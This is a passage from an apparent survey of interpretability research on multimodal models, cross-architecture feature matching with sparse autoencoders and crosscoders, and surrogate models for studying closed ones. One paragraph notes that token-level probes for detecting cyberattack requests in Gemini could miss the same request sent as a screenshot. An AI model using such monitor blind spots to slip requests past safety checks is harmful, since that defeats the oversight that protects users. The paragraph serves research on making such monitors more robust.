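Scoring retrieval heads requires only the attention rows for the answer tokens, about 2 GB per token for 1,024 heads at a million tokens, so memory doesn't explain the gap for these heads. A bigger obstacle is that open models with million-token windows tend to use sparse, compressed or recurrent layers, so prompt length and architecture change together. LongCat-Flash, an MoE model from the Chinese company Meituan, could help separate their effects. In *Efficient Context Scaling with LongCat ZigZag Attention*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues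 (2025) converted it from full to sparse attention partway through training and extended its context window to a million tokens. Researchers could score the retrieval heads of both versions on prompts short enough for both, then track the same heads in the sparse version on longer prompts.

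## Text-only models and natively multimodal models

Nearly all the experiments described so far used text prompts, even when the model could also read images. Gemini and several of the leading open models accept images, and some accept sound or video. Training on these inputs could add new mechanisms without changing the ones a model uses for text, or it could change those too. Researchers who work only with text could also overlook features that respond to both words and images, circuits that handle only images, and the points where information passes from an image to the text.

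### How an image enters the model

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs. In late fusion, each modality (a kind of input, such as text, images or sound) first passes through its own network. The usual example is an image encoder attached to a trained language model. In early fusion, a single transformer processes text tokens and raw pieces of the image together from its first layer.

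Their early-fusion models cut an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. One linear layer maps the 588 color values in a patch to the width of the residual stream, and the transformer then treats the patch as another token. Unlike text tokens, patches can attend to one another in both directions.

Shukor and colleagues call a model native if it was trained from scratch on all modalities together, so both designs can be native. Other papers use the word differently. An and colleagues apply it to models such as Qwen3-VL, in which separate encoders feed a joint network. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, reserve it for models trained from scratch that can also generate images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses it for models whose training loss is computed only on text tokens. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language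 Generation* (2026) describes LLaVA, an open model with a pretrained image encoder, as "early fusion", the opposite of Shukor and colleagues' usage.

Performance doesn't show which design a model uses either. Across 457 training runs, Shukor and colleagues found that early and late fusion reached about the same prediction loss for the same amount of computation, though early fusion did slightly better in small models.

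### Experts for images and experts for text

Shukor and colleagues also trained early-fusion MoE models with eight experts per layer, one of which processes each token. They let the router learn its own assignments and then measured how unevenly each expert's tokens were divided between text and images. If a share $p$ of an expert's tokens are image patches, its specialization is

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

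An expert scores 0 if it handles equal shares of text and image tokens, 0.53 if 90% of its tokens are image patches, and 1 if it handles only images. In a model with one billion active parameters, the average score was high in the first layers, fell toward the middle and rose again in the last layers, so text and images share more experts in the middle layers. This agrees with the earlier account of routing, in which tokens with similar activations go to similar experts. The activations of an image patch and a word have little in common when they enter the network, but may become more similar once they represent what the patch and the word refer to.

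The learned router also outperformed a fixed rule that sent all patches to one expert and all text to another, so some sharing of experts seems useful. However, the scores count only routing decisions and don't measure what the experts contribute. The study also covers only one arrangement of experts. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B selects 10 of 512 experts, which allows much narrower specialization. In such a model, a text-only survey could make experts that mainly process images seem almost unused.

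### Features shared by words, pictures and sounds

A model can send text and images to different experts and still represent them with shared features in the residual stream. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models give inputs with the same meaning similar activations in their middle layers, whatever the language or modality. They compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in LLaVA and in Chameleon, an early-fusion model from Meta. In both models, a photograph's activations were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions.

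The same paper also applied the logit lens to plain red, green, blue and black images in LLaVA. In some middle layers, the nearest word in the entire vocabulary was the correct color name more than 20% of the time.

To test for a causal role, they gave Chameleon images with two colors. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the activations at the patches of one color with the unembedding vector of a new color's name minus that of the old one, then asked which colors the image contained. At the best layer, Chameleon named both the new color and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. If the edit had only made Chameleon more likely to say the new word, it should have named the untouched color less reliably. The result shows that Chameleon can use a color word written at an image position, but not that real images normally put one there.

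Serra and colleagues' measurements of Chameleon seem to conflict with the idea of a shared space. They found image and text activations nearly perpendicular in every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10 (1 means the same direction). Both results can hold if each modality has a large component of its own and the shared meaning is a small addition. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, standing for "image", "text" and "dog":

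$$x_{\text{image}} = a + 0.25\,c, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = b + 0.25\,c, \qquad \cos(x_{\text{image}}, x_{\text{text}}) = \frac{0.0625}{1.0625} \approx 0.06$$

The similarity would be 0 for a caption about something unrelated. Wu and colleagues subtract the average similarity for mismatched pairs, so their test would detect the shared part even though the raw similarity is tiny. The large components still matter for a probe, because a text-trained probe $w$ gives the picture of a dog and the word "dog" scores that differ by $w \cdot (a - b)$. Its cut-off may therefore be wrong for images even when the "dog" direction is the same.

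Sound gave similar results in SALMONN, which connects audio encoders to a language model. Its activations for ten-second clips were closer to the clips' own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels. Wu and colleagues then played the model 1,000 animal sounds and asked it whether each animal was a mammal. Adding the difference between two animals' word vectors at layer 13 shifted the answer toward the one for the new animal, and larger additions shifted it further. These results come from a single model that adds sound to a language model, so they do not show how a model trained on sound from the start would behave.

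Some of the merging may also happen before the input reaches the language model. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes a single encoder for images, video and sound, built on the reasoning that a bark and a video of a running dog both require the concept "dog". If features merge in the encoder, researchers who study only the language model's residual stream would see the shared features but not how they formed.

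The evidence from Claude also points to shared features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text, but some of the features also responded to images. Anthropic reports that features for entities such as San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin and lithium respond to pictures of the entity as well as to its name in many languages. A sparse autoencoder trained on text can therefore be useful for images in a proprietary model. But it would miss features that are active only on images, because they would never have appeared in its training data. Comparing its reconstruction error on image tokens and on text would give an idea of how much it misses.

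Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, continued this work on Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. They studied pictures made of text, including faces drawn with keyboard characters (ASCII art) and drawings in SVG, a code that describes shapes. One feature in Haiku 3.5 responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to prose about eyes in several languages. Its response depended on context, so an @ sign activated it only after lines that suggested the top of a head, and an SVG circle only after the circle for the face. In a drawing of a dog, moving the code for the mouth away from the code for the eyes made a "mouth" feature respond to the red collar instead.

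The features also affected what Claude drew. The researchers used plain sentences to find a "smile" feature in Sonnet 4.5, and suppressing it turned a smiling SVG face into a frowning one. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. All the inputs were text, so despite the paper's title, the results aren't evidence about photographs. A language model trained without images might have the same features, and testing an open text-only model would show whether image training contributes anything.

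### Where image information reaches the text

Serra and colleagues traced how the content of an image gets to the position where the model writes its answer, which shared features don't show. They studied six families of models. Chameleon and Emu3 are natively multimodal by the paper's definition. The other four, LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, started from pretrained language models. In all of them, a special token marks the end of the image.

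Attention maps alone would have been misleading about where Chameleon holds information about an image. In the model's middle and later layers, the last image patch received 66% to 86% of the attention from the text to the image part of the prompt, but its activation held almost no information about what the image showed. This patch resembles the attention sinks described earlier. The end-of-image token received less attention in those layers but held much more information. Of the 30 activations for other images that were closest to its own, over 40% came from images of the same kind of animal.

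They then stopped text tokens from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. The scores below come from standard tests of question answering and caption writing, which use different scales:

| Model | Task | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
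| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the information from an image reaches the text through the end-of-image token, which Serra and colleagues call a narrow gate. When the task was to name an animal, blocking that token reduced the score from 0.46 to 0.01, while blocking all the image tokens left it at 0.47. LLaVA doesn't need the end-of-image token. Blocking its image tokens reduced its score on questions to zero, but a model without access to the picture should still guess some answers correctly, so the block probably disrupted LLaVA in other ways too.

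Emu3 fits the description less well. The paper reports that blocking the gate hurt both native models more than blocking the image tokens did, but on question answering, blocking the image tokens hurt Emu3 more. The image-generating version of Emu3 had also been fine-tuned for the study to answer questions, which may have affected the route.

To test whether the gate is sufficient, the researchers copied the end-of-image token's activation from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another. At the best layers, Chameleon's output then favored the copied animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3's in about 75%. The same patch had no effect in LLaVA.

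Serra and colleagues suggest that the gate comes from a combination of training from scratch, learning to generate images, and using an encoder that turns images into codes for small visual details. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no gate, so generating images isn't enough on its own to produce one. The experiments can't separate the remaining causes, because Chameleon and Emu3 share all of them. Training can also remove the gate. When the researchers fine-tuned the native models with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, the models learned to pass the information through other tokens, which shows that the same architecture can support either route.

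Shukor and colleagues' models are trained from scratch, take images as continuous patches and output only text. None of the six families combines all three features. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) found that in models that place encoded image tokens next to text, text activations change in early layers and image activations change later. In three models it classes as native (EVE, SOLO and SAIL), both change early, although SAIL's attention pattern differs from the other two models' patterns.

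*Through the LENS* (2026) found that text and images mix gradually toward the late layers of LLaVA. In Qwen3-VL, they mix early, then partly separate, then recombine. Both models have a separate image encoder, so knowing that a proprietary model has one wouldn't indicate which layers to search for shared features.

### Two circuits for one task

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) tests whether a model uses the same parts to solve a problem presented as text and as an image. The study ran Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the color of an object from its position in a scene, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. For arithmetic, the models received "56 + 14" either as typed text or as a picture of those characters. All three models have image encoders,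 but Gemma 3's language model was trained on images from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model.

The researchers estimated the importance of every attention head and neuron at each position with attribution patching. They kept the smallest circuit that reproduced more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, this took 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which occupy more tokens. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either and corrected for chance, much as Olson and colleagues did for shared experts. On the resulting scale, random circuits of the same sizes score 0% and identical circuits score 100%. The researchers also exchanged parts of the two circuits to see whether one could do the other's job:

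| Part of the prompt | Overlap | After exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The data (the image, or the text describing it) | About 0% | No better than random components |
| The question | 12% | Circuit still works |
| The final token, where the answer begins | 38% | Circuit still works |

The low overlap for the question is surprising because its words are identical in both versions. The exchange suggests that several sets of components in the model can do the same job, and that the method picks a different set each time. Two circuits found on different text prompts for the same task might also overlap only partly, so their overlap would be a fairer standard than 100%. The results for the data are clearer and show that the components that process a list of objects don't process a picture of them.

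Nikankin and colleagues also found that image activations become more similar to the matching text activations with depth, but mostly after the model has already passed the information on to later positions. They copied the image activations from late layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between images and text. Doing the same with text activations usually improved accuracy less. These results are for the best pair of layers, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Accuracy on factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Knowing where a model looks up facts about the word "Colosseum" therefore may not explain how it answers questions about a photograph of the building.

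The probes described earlier for detecting cyberattack requests in Gemini score individual tokens of a typed request. If Gemini processes images as these open models do, such a probe could miss the same request in a screenshot. A probe at the position where the model begins to answer would be more likely to catch it, since the two circuits are most alike there.

### Changed mechanisms or added ones

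Multimodal training seems to add mechanisms rather than change existing ones, but the evidence against change is weak because none of these experiments tracked a text mechanism while a model was learning to process images.

An and colleagues describe late-fusion models whose developers freeze the language model's weights and train only the connection to the encoder. On a text-only prompt, such a model performs the same computation as the original language model, so every circuit found in the original still applies. This is no longer guaranteed if developers also train the language model further, as many do.

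A model trained from scratch on text and images has no earlier text-only version to compare it with. Gemma 3 had largely separate circuits for the two modalities despite its joint training, which suggests that image training added circuits rather than changing the ones for text. But text and images also share components near the answer and experts in the middle layers, where image training would be most likely to alter how the model handles text.

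Shukor and colleagues compared early-fusion models trained from scratch with models that began as DCLM-1B, a text model trained on more than two trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch matched the others on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but on text and mixed documents they may need up to a trillion. These figures measure prediction loss and mostly reflect DCLM-1B's earlier training on text, so they don't show which mechanisms either model uses. Researchers could build on these runs to test that directly, by locating the induction and retrieval heads in DCLM-1B and checking whether the same heads still perform the same functions after training on images. Continuing to train a second copy on text alone would show how much of any change comes from the images.

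## Comparing learned features across architectures

Researchers can compare tens of thousands of features in two models at once without deciding beforehand which ones matter, whereas following one head from model to model tests a single mechanism. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit this comparison because they need only a residual stream, which transformers, Mamba models and MoE models all have.

### Matching features by their activity

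One approach is to train a separate SAE on each model, run both models on the same text and record how strongly each feature responds to every token. Two features match if their responses rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues measure this in *Towards Universality* with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If $v_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ in model A, its score is its best correlation with any feature $j$ in model B:

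$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ is a feature's average activation and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Suppose model A has a feature for animals, model B has three features that might match it, and both models read "The dog ate. The cat ran."

| Feature | The | dog | ate | . | The | cat | ran | . | Correlation with A's feature |
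|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, animals | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| B, first candidate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| B, second candidate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| B, third candidate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.31 |

B's first candidate scores highest, but the one that responds only to "dog" comes close, because A's feature happens to respond more strongly to "dog" than to "cat". More text would widen the gap. A simpler measure, the Jaccard score, ignores how strongly the features respond and divides the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The three candidates score 1, 0.5 and 0.

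Neither measure uses a feature's direction inside its model, so the two models can have different widths. But they need the same tokenizer, or some way to line up their tokens.

### Training one crosscoder on both models

A crosscoder needs no matching step. At each token it takes the activations of both models, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and computes a single list of feature strengths $f_i$. Each feature has one output vector, called its decoder vector, for each model:

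$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

The standard version minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$\|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

Researchers then sort the features by the lengths of their decoder vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the ratio

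$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A feature with length 2 in both models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with length 2 in model A and 0.1 in model B scores 0.95 and belongs almost entirely to model A. *SharedSAE* (2026), a related proposal, uses one feature dictionary across language models.

The crosscoder's objective favors features shared by both models, since a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations saves space in the dictionary. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on artificial data with known concepts, every type they tried learned the concepts specific to one model later than the shared ones.

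### What a score has to beat

SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs trained on the same model find somewhat different features. The features differ a little more when the SAEs are trained on two models that have the same architecture but different random seeds. A mismatch between architectures can therefore count as evidence of an architectural effect only if it is larger than the mismatch between seeds.

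The dictionaries should also be the same size. Matching pairs each feature with its closest candidate, so a larger dictionary offers more chances of a close match. But it may also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, each of which matches the broad feature poorly. The models should have trained on the same data, and the SAEs should be about equally good. SAE quality can matter a lot. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) could keep 20% to 30% of feature pairs when they compared public Pythia SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2% to 4% with their own SAEs, trained on 100 million.

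A model with random weights is another useful baseline. SAEs find interpretable features even in such a model, but most respond to a single token, because random layers preserve the input token's identity. When Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70m with a randomized copy, they could keep only about 1% of the feature pairs, and the geometry of those features had little in common between the two models.

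### Mamba and Pythia

Wang and colleagues used most of these controls when they compared Pythia (160 million parameters) and Mamba (130 million), which have the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of each model and matched the features on a million tokens of web text.

| Pythia features matched with | Candidates for each feature | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
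| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 294,912 | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia with a different seed | 294,912 | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 589,824 | 0.74 |

Even a perfect copy of Pythia would score about 0.81 for feature similarity. A second Pythia trained from a different seed scored 0.05 lower, and Mamba, which also has a different architecture, scored only another 0.02 lower. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar but slightly lower scores.

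The gap of 0.02 may understate the difference between the architectures, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so twice as many candidate matches. Matching against only every second Mamba layer would remove this advantage. It's also unclear how much the score varies between seeds, since there is only one extra Pythia seed.

The average correlation of 0.74 may overstate how similar the two models' features are. Wang and colleagues looked at the matched pairs and had GPT-4o grade the complexity of the features. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. More than 30% of Pythia's features have a match above 0.95. Features that respond to a theme across many contexts usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below 0.2 have no clear meaning. Both models read the same tokens,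 so many of the closest matches may show only that both keep track of the current token.

Comparing each feature's score in Mamba with its score in the second Pythia largely removes this problem, because complexity lowers both scores. The small gap between them is therefore better evidence for shared features than the high average. Reporting the gap separately for complex features would be better still, because most safety research is about them.

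The matches also line up by depth. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually has its best match near layer $2l$ of Mamba, about the same fraction of the way through the network. The alignment is looser at the start, where Mamba's first seven layers tend to match Pythia's first three.

### Induction, one token later

Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find how Mamba completes the pattern A B … A. They ran the model on random sequences and replaced parts of the computation with values from a run in which B was a different token. Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. They describe layer 20 as a weaker contributor, but at distances of 64 and 128 their figures show a larger effect for layer 12 (about 2) than for layer 20, so the circuit may change somewhat with distance.

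To find when layer 17 stores the pair, they replaced what the layer writes to its state at different positions. This mattered only at the token after B. There the short convolution, which is four tokens wide, combines A and B. Changing either one in the convolution's input lowered B's logit by at least 8.

This is one token later than in a transformer, and Wang and colleagues call the delay "off-by-one". They also saw it in sentences where the model has to name the recipient of a gift. Each name entered the state one token late. Mamba could in principle store the information without the delay, and they don't know why the delay occurs.

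They conclude that both architectures implement the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of how similar the circuits are. As with Arora and colleagues' Mamba models, the conclusion holds only if the description of the algorithm leaves out the position where the pair forms.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on a difference between the architectures. The researchers used Jaccard scores to compare the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They class 99.98% of Mamba's 12,288 features as aligned with a Pythia feature, so their main result favors universality. Based on the remaining three features, they suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated bits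 of formatting in one "junk drawer" feature, while Pythia keeps them apart.

The evidence is one pair of features, a Mamba feature and its closest match in Pythia. The Mamba feature activates on times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and a capitalized Spanish word. The Pythia feature activates only on the line break after a time in a table.

The difference in dictionary size undermines this contrast. Pythia's SAE has 32,768 features, while Mamba's has little more than a third as many and may have to combine things that a larger one can separate. Nagaraj and colleagues reply that the combined items all involve formatting, which they think fits a limit of the architecture better than a lack of dictionary space. But a small SAE might also save space by combining rare kinds of formatting. Another weakness of the memory explanation is that the SAE reads the residual stream,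 not the recurrent state, and Mamba's stream is wider than Pythia's (768 numbers against 512). The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis and calls for SAEs of equal relative size.

The 99.98% figure is also much weaker evidence than it seems. The best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.412, and the researchers set the cut-off for "aligned" at 0.35 after seeing this range. Even in the best pair, both features are active on only 41% of the tokens that activate at least one of them. Unrelated features can reach such scores if they are active often enough. For example, a Mamba feature that is active on 38% of all tokens would score 0.38 against a Pythia feature that is always active. Scores for random pairs would show whether this happened, but the paper leaves them to future work. It also tests only one seed of each model, so it does little to support or weaken the earlier comparison.

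### "Shared" features in an MoE model and a dense one

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models, one MoE and one dense, with equal numbers of active parameters. They trained both on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories, and used a crosscoder to compare the outputs of the models' third layers.

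A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared, even though the two decoder vectors of these features, one for each model, had a cosine similarity near zero. The "shared" label depends only on the lengths of the vectors, not their directions. A feature gets this label when its activations help to reconstruct both models' activations, which can happen without a common concept. For example, if one model has a feature for Python code and the other has one for indentation, the two are active on many of the same tokens, so the crosscoder can save space by treating them as one.

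The same feature can have perpendicular vectors in two models. Suppose the dense model represents "dog" as $(1, 0)$ and "cat" as $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the MoE model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with "dog" at $(0, 1)$ and "cat" at $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Each animal's two vectors are perpendicular, yet the distance between "dog" and "cat" is 0.63 in both models. Even two Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds differ by a rotation, so the raw cosine between features from separately trained models is almost no evidence of whether they share a meaning.

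Chaudhari and colleagues responded by setting aside some features as shared from the start and giving each of these the *same* decoder vector in both models. This version explained about 87% of the variance and produced the following counts:

| Class | Features | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 910 | 4% |
| Dense-only | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

The features set aside as shared now had a similarity of about 1, but only because the design requires it. The other shared features still matched poorly, and some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, which would rarely happen by chance in a space with many dimensions. These opposite pairs may correct for the tied features, which add the same vector to both reconstructions, by pushing the reconstructions apart where the models differ.

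"Dense-only" is also a loose term, because the paper's formula applies it to any feature whose MoE vector is less than 60% as long as its dense vector. If the dense model's activations were larger than the MoE model's, more features would meet this criterion, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling the activations to prevent this.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model learns fewer and more specialized features. Their data fit this poorly, since MoE-only features were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only features were active less often. They also didn't examine what any of the features respond to, or run the crosscoder on two dense models with different seeds. The experiment gives a useful reason for caution about crosscoders, but it doesn't yet show how many features an MoE model shares with a dense one.

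### Comparing the arrangement of features

When two models have different axes, researchers can compare how features relate to one another instead of each feature's direction. Lan and colleagues did this for several pairs of dense transformers. They matched features by correlation, then used two measures to compare the decoder vectors of the matched features as a group.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the main directions in two sets of vectors and measures how well a linear map can align them. Features from middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. Groups of related features also scored high in two small Pythia models, with 0.65 for 126 calendar features and 0.83 for 24 emotion features. However, country features in two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models did not score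 clearly higher than random pairings.

The other measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every pair of features in each model and correlates the two lists of distances. A rotation $R$ preserves all distances, because $\|Rx - Ry\| = \|x - y\|$, so two spaces that differed only by a rotation would score 1. The Gemma models scored 0.195, far above the random score of 0.0004 but also far below 1. SVCCA is unaffected by how much each main direction has been stretched, which may be why its score is so much higher. The two spaces therefore resemble each other up to a linear map, but the distances don't support the stronger description "up to rotation".

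The result also covers only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their five strongest tokens, which usually left about 20%. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same Pythia-70m, using relatively little text, averaged only 0.376 between corresponding layers, so a low score can come from the SAEs rather than the model. The study included no recurrent or MoE models.

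### Reserving features for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the crosscoder to make it better at finding differences. Their dedicated feature crosscoder splits the dictionary into a shared set $S$, a set $E_A$ that can reconstruct only model A, and a set $E_B$ that can reconstruct only model B:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in S \cup E_A} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in S \cup E_B} f_i\, d_i^B$$

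The method was used to compare two pairs of models. The first pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which are both dense. The second was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model, and a dense Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained further. The models in each pair have different tokenizers. Where one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the method uses the activation at the last token of each version. This worked for about 99% of the texts tested.

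They also checked whether the shared features mean the same thing in both models, which decoder lengths alone can't show. They took a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The original vector's highest similarity to any single feature was only 0.38, so the crosscoder had evidently learned a broader correspondence between the two models' activation spaces.

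They tested the reserved features separately with model stitching, the technique from *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature's vector, and steered each model with its version of the vector. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were. As intended, the reserved features transferred less well than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. A failed transfer could also mean that the map is inaccurate for that feature, since minimizing average error gives little weight to rare features.

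Steering confirmed several differences in behavior. One feature in Qwen controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controls claims of American superiority. In gpt-oss-20b, one feature controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not expected to find. These differences seem to come more from training data and safety training than from architecture, though the paper makes no claim about their origin.

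The researchers fixed the size of the reserved sets at 5% of each model's dictionary, or 6,554 features, so the size is not a finding. Most of these features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Across five runs with different seeds and set sizes, the Communist Party feature always appeared, the American one appeared in four, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan appeared in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a feature exclusive to Qwen is a *representation* that Llama lacks. Llama may still represent the concept in some other way.

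### Which levels of transfer a match can support

Feature matching is direct evidence that features transfer between architectures if the scores are close to those between two seeds of the same architecture. Such evidence exists for recurrent models with around 150 million parameters. None of the MoE comparisons in this section has a seed baseline, although the steering results suggest that crosscoders can at least find individual differences.

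There is less evidence for the other levels. Matched features tend to lie at similar relative depths, which helps a researcher decide where to look for a component but doesn't identify it. A fitted map or a crosscoder can translate some directions from one model to another. Correlated activations alone don't show that either model uses the feature, but steering can test whether the translated direction has the same effect on behavior.

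Matching features between two models can't establish that they share an algorithm. In Mamba's induction circuit, layer 17 joins tokens A and B inside its convolution and keeps the pair in its recurrent state, but SAEs on the residual stream aren't applied to the convolution or the state. Every feature in the stream could have a perfect match in Pythia even though the two models form the pair at different positions, a difference that took path patching to find.

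## What an open model can tell us about a closed one

Most people who want to know how a proprietary model works can only send it prompts and read the replies. They can instead study an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and argue that the results also hold for the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how well this works for identifying which parts of a prompt an answer depends on.

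### What log-probabilities reveal

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For a token $t$,

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s e^{z \cdot u_s}$$

where $z$ is the rescaled activation after the last layer and $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. Outsiders can't calculate $C$, because it depends on every token in the vocabulary and the service returns only a few. But $C$ is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when they subtract one log-probability from another:

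$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

If a service returns log-probabilities of −0.1 for "true" and −2.4 for "false", the log-odds $\ell$ are 2.3. This number is a linear readout of the last layer, even though the outsider knows neither $z$ nor $v$. The researchers added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each label, so their log-odds are only approximately a linear readout.

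They then deleted one sentence from the prompt and measured the log-odds again. If the deletion changes the last activation by $\Delta z$, the log-odds change by

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

The researchers call $\Delta\ell$ the attribution of that sentence. It depends on how far the activation moves along $v$, so a deletion can change the activation a great deal and still have an attribution of zero if the change is perpendicular to $v$.

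### Four kinds of agreement

The study compares a surrogate $S$ with a target $T$ in four ways:

| Measure | What the researchers correlate | Access needed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | $\ell_S$ with $\ell_T$, across prompts | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution fidelity | $\Delta\ell_S$ with $\Delta\ell_T$, across deletions | Log-probabilities |
| Mechanistic fidelity | The same internal signal in both models, such as attention to a sentence | Weights |
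| Cross-level fidelity | An internal signal in $S$ with $\Delta\ell_T$ | Log-probabilities |

Each score is a squared correlation, $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. The reason for using it is that some linear map $A$ might translate the surrogate's activations into the target's, so that $z_T \approx A z_S$. If the map also translates the answer direction, so that $A^\top v_T \approx c\,v_S$ for some number $c$, then

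$$\ell_T = z_T \cdot v_T \approx z_S \cdot (A^\top v_T) \approx c\,\ell_S$$

and $r^2$ should be close to 1. A low score therefore rules out a close match of this kind. A high score doesn't establish one, because different computations can produce correlated outputs.

The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. The researchers ran five models themselves: Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They used online services to run six more: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The study counts these larger Llama models as "closed", although Meta has published their weights.

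| Median $r^2$ on BoolQ | Open with open | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Attributions | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | n/a |
| Size of the change in activation | 0.843 | n/a |
| Direction of the change, relative to $v$ | 0.201 | n/a |
| Attention in one model with attributions in the other | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The closed targets were no harder to match than the open ones. A surrogate would probably make many of the same errors about another open model as it does about GPT-4o.

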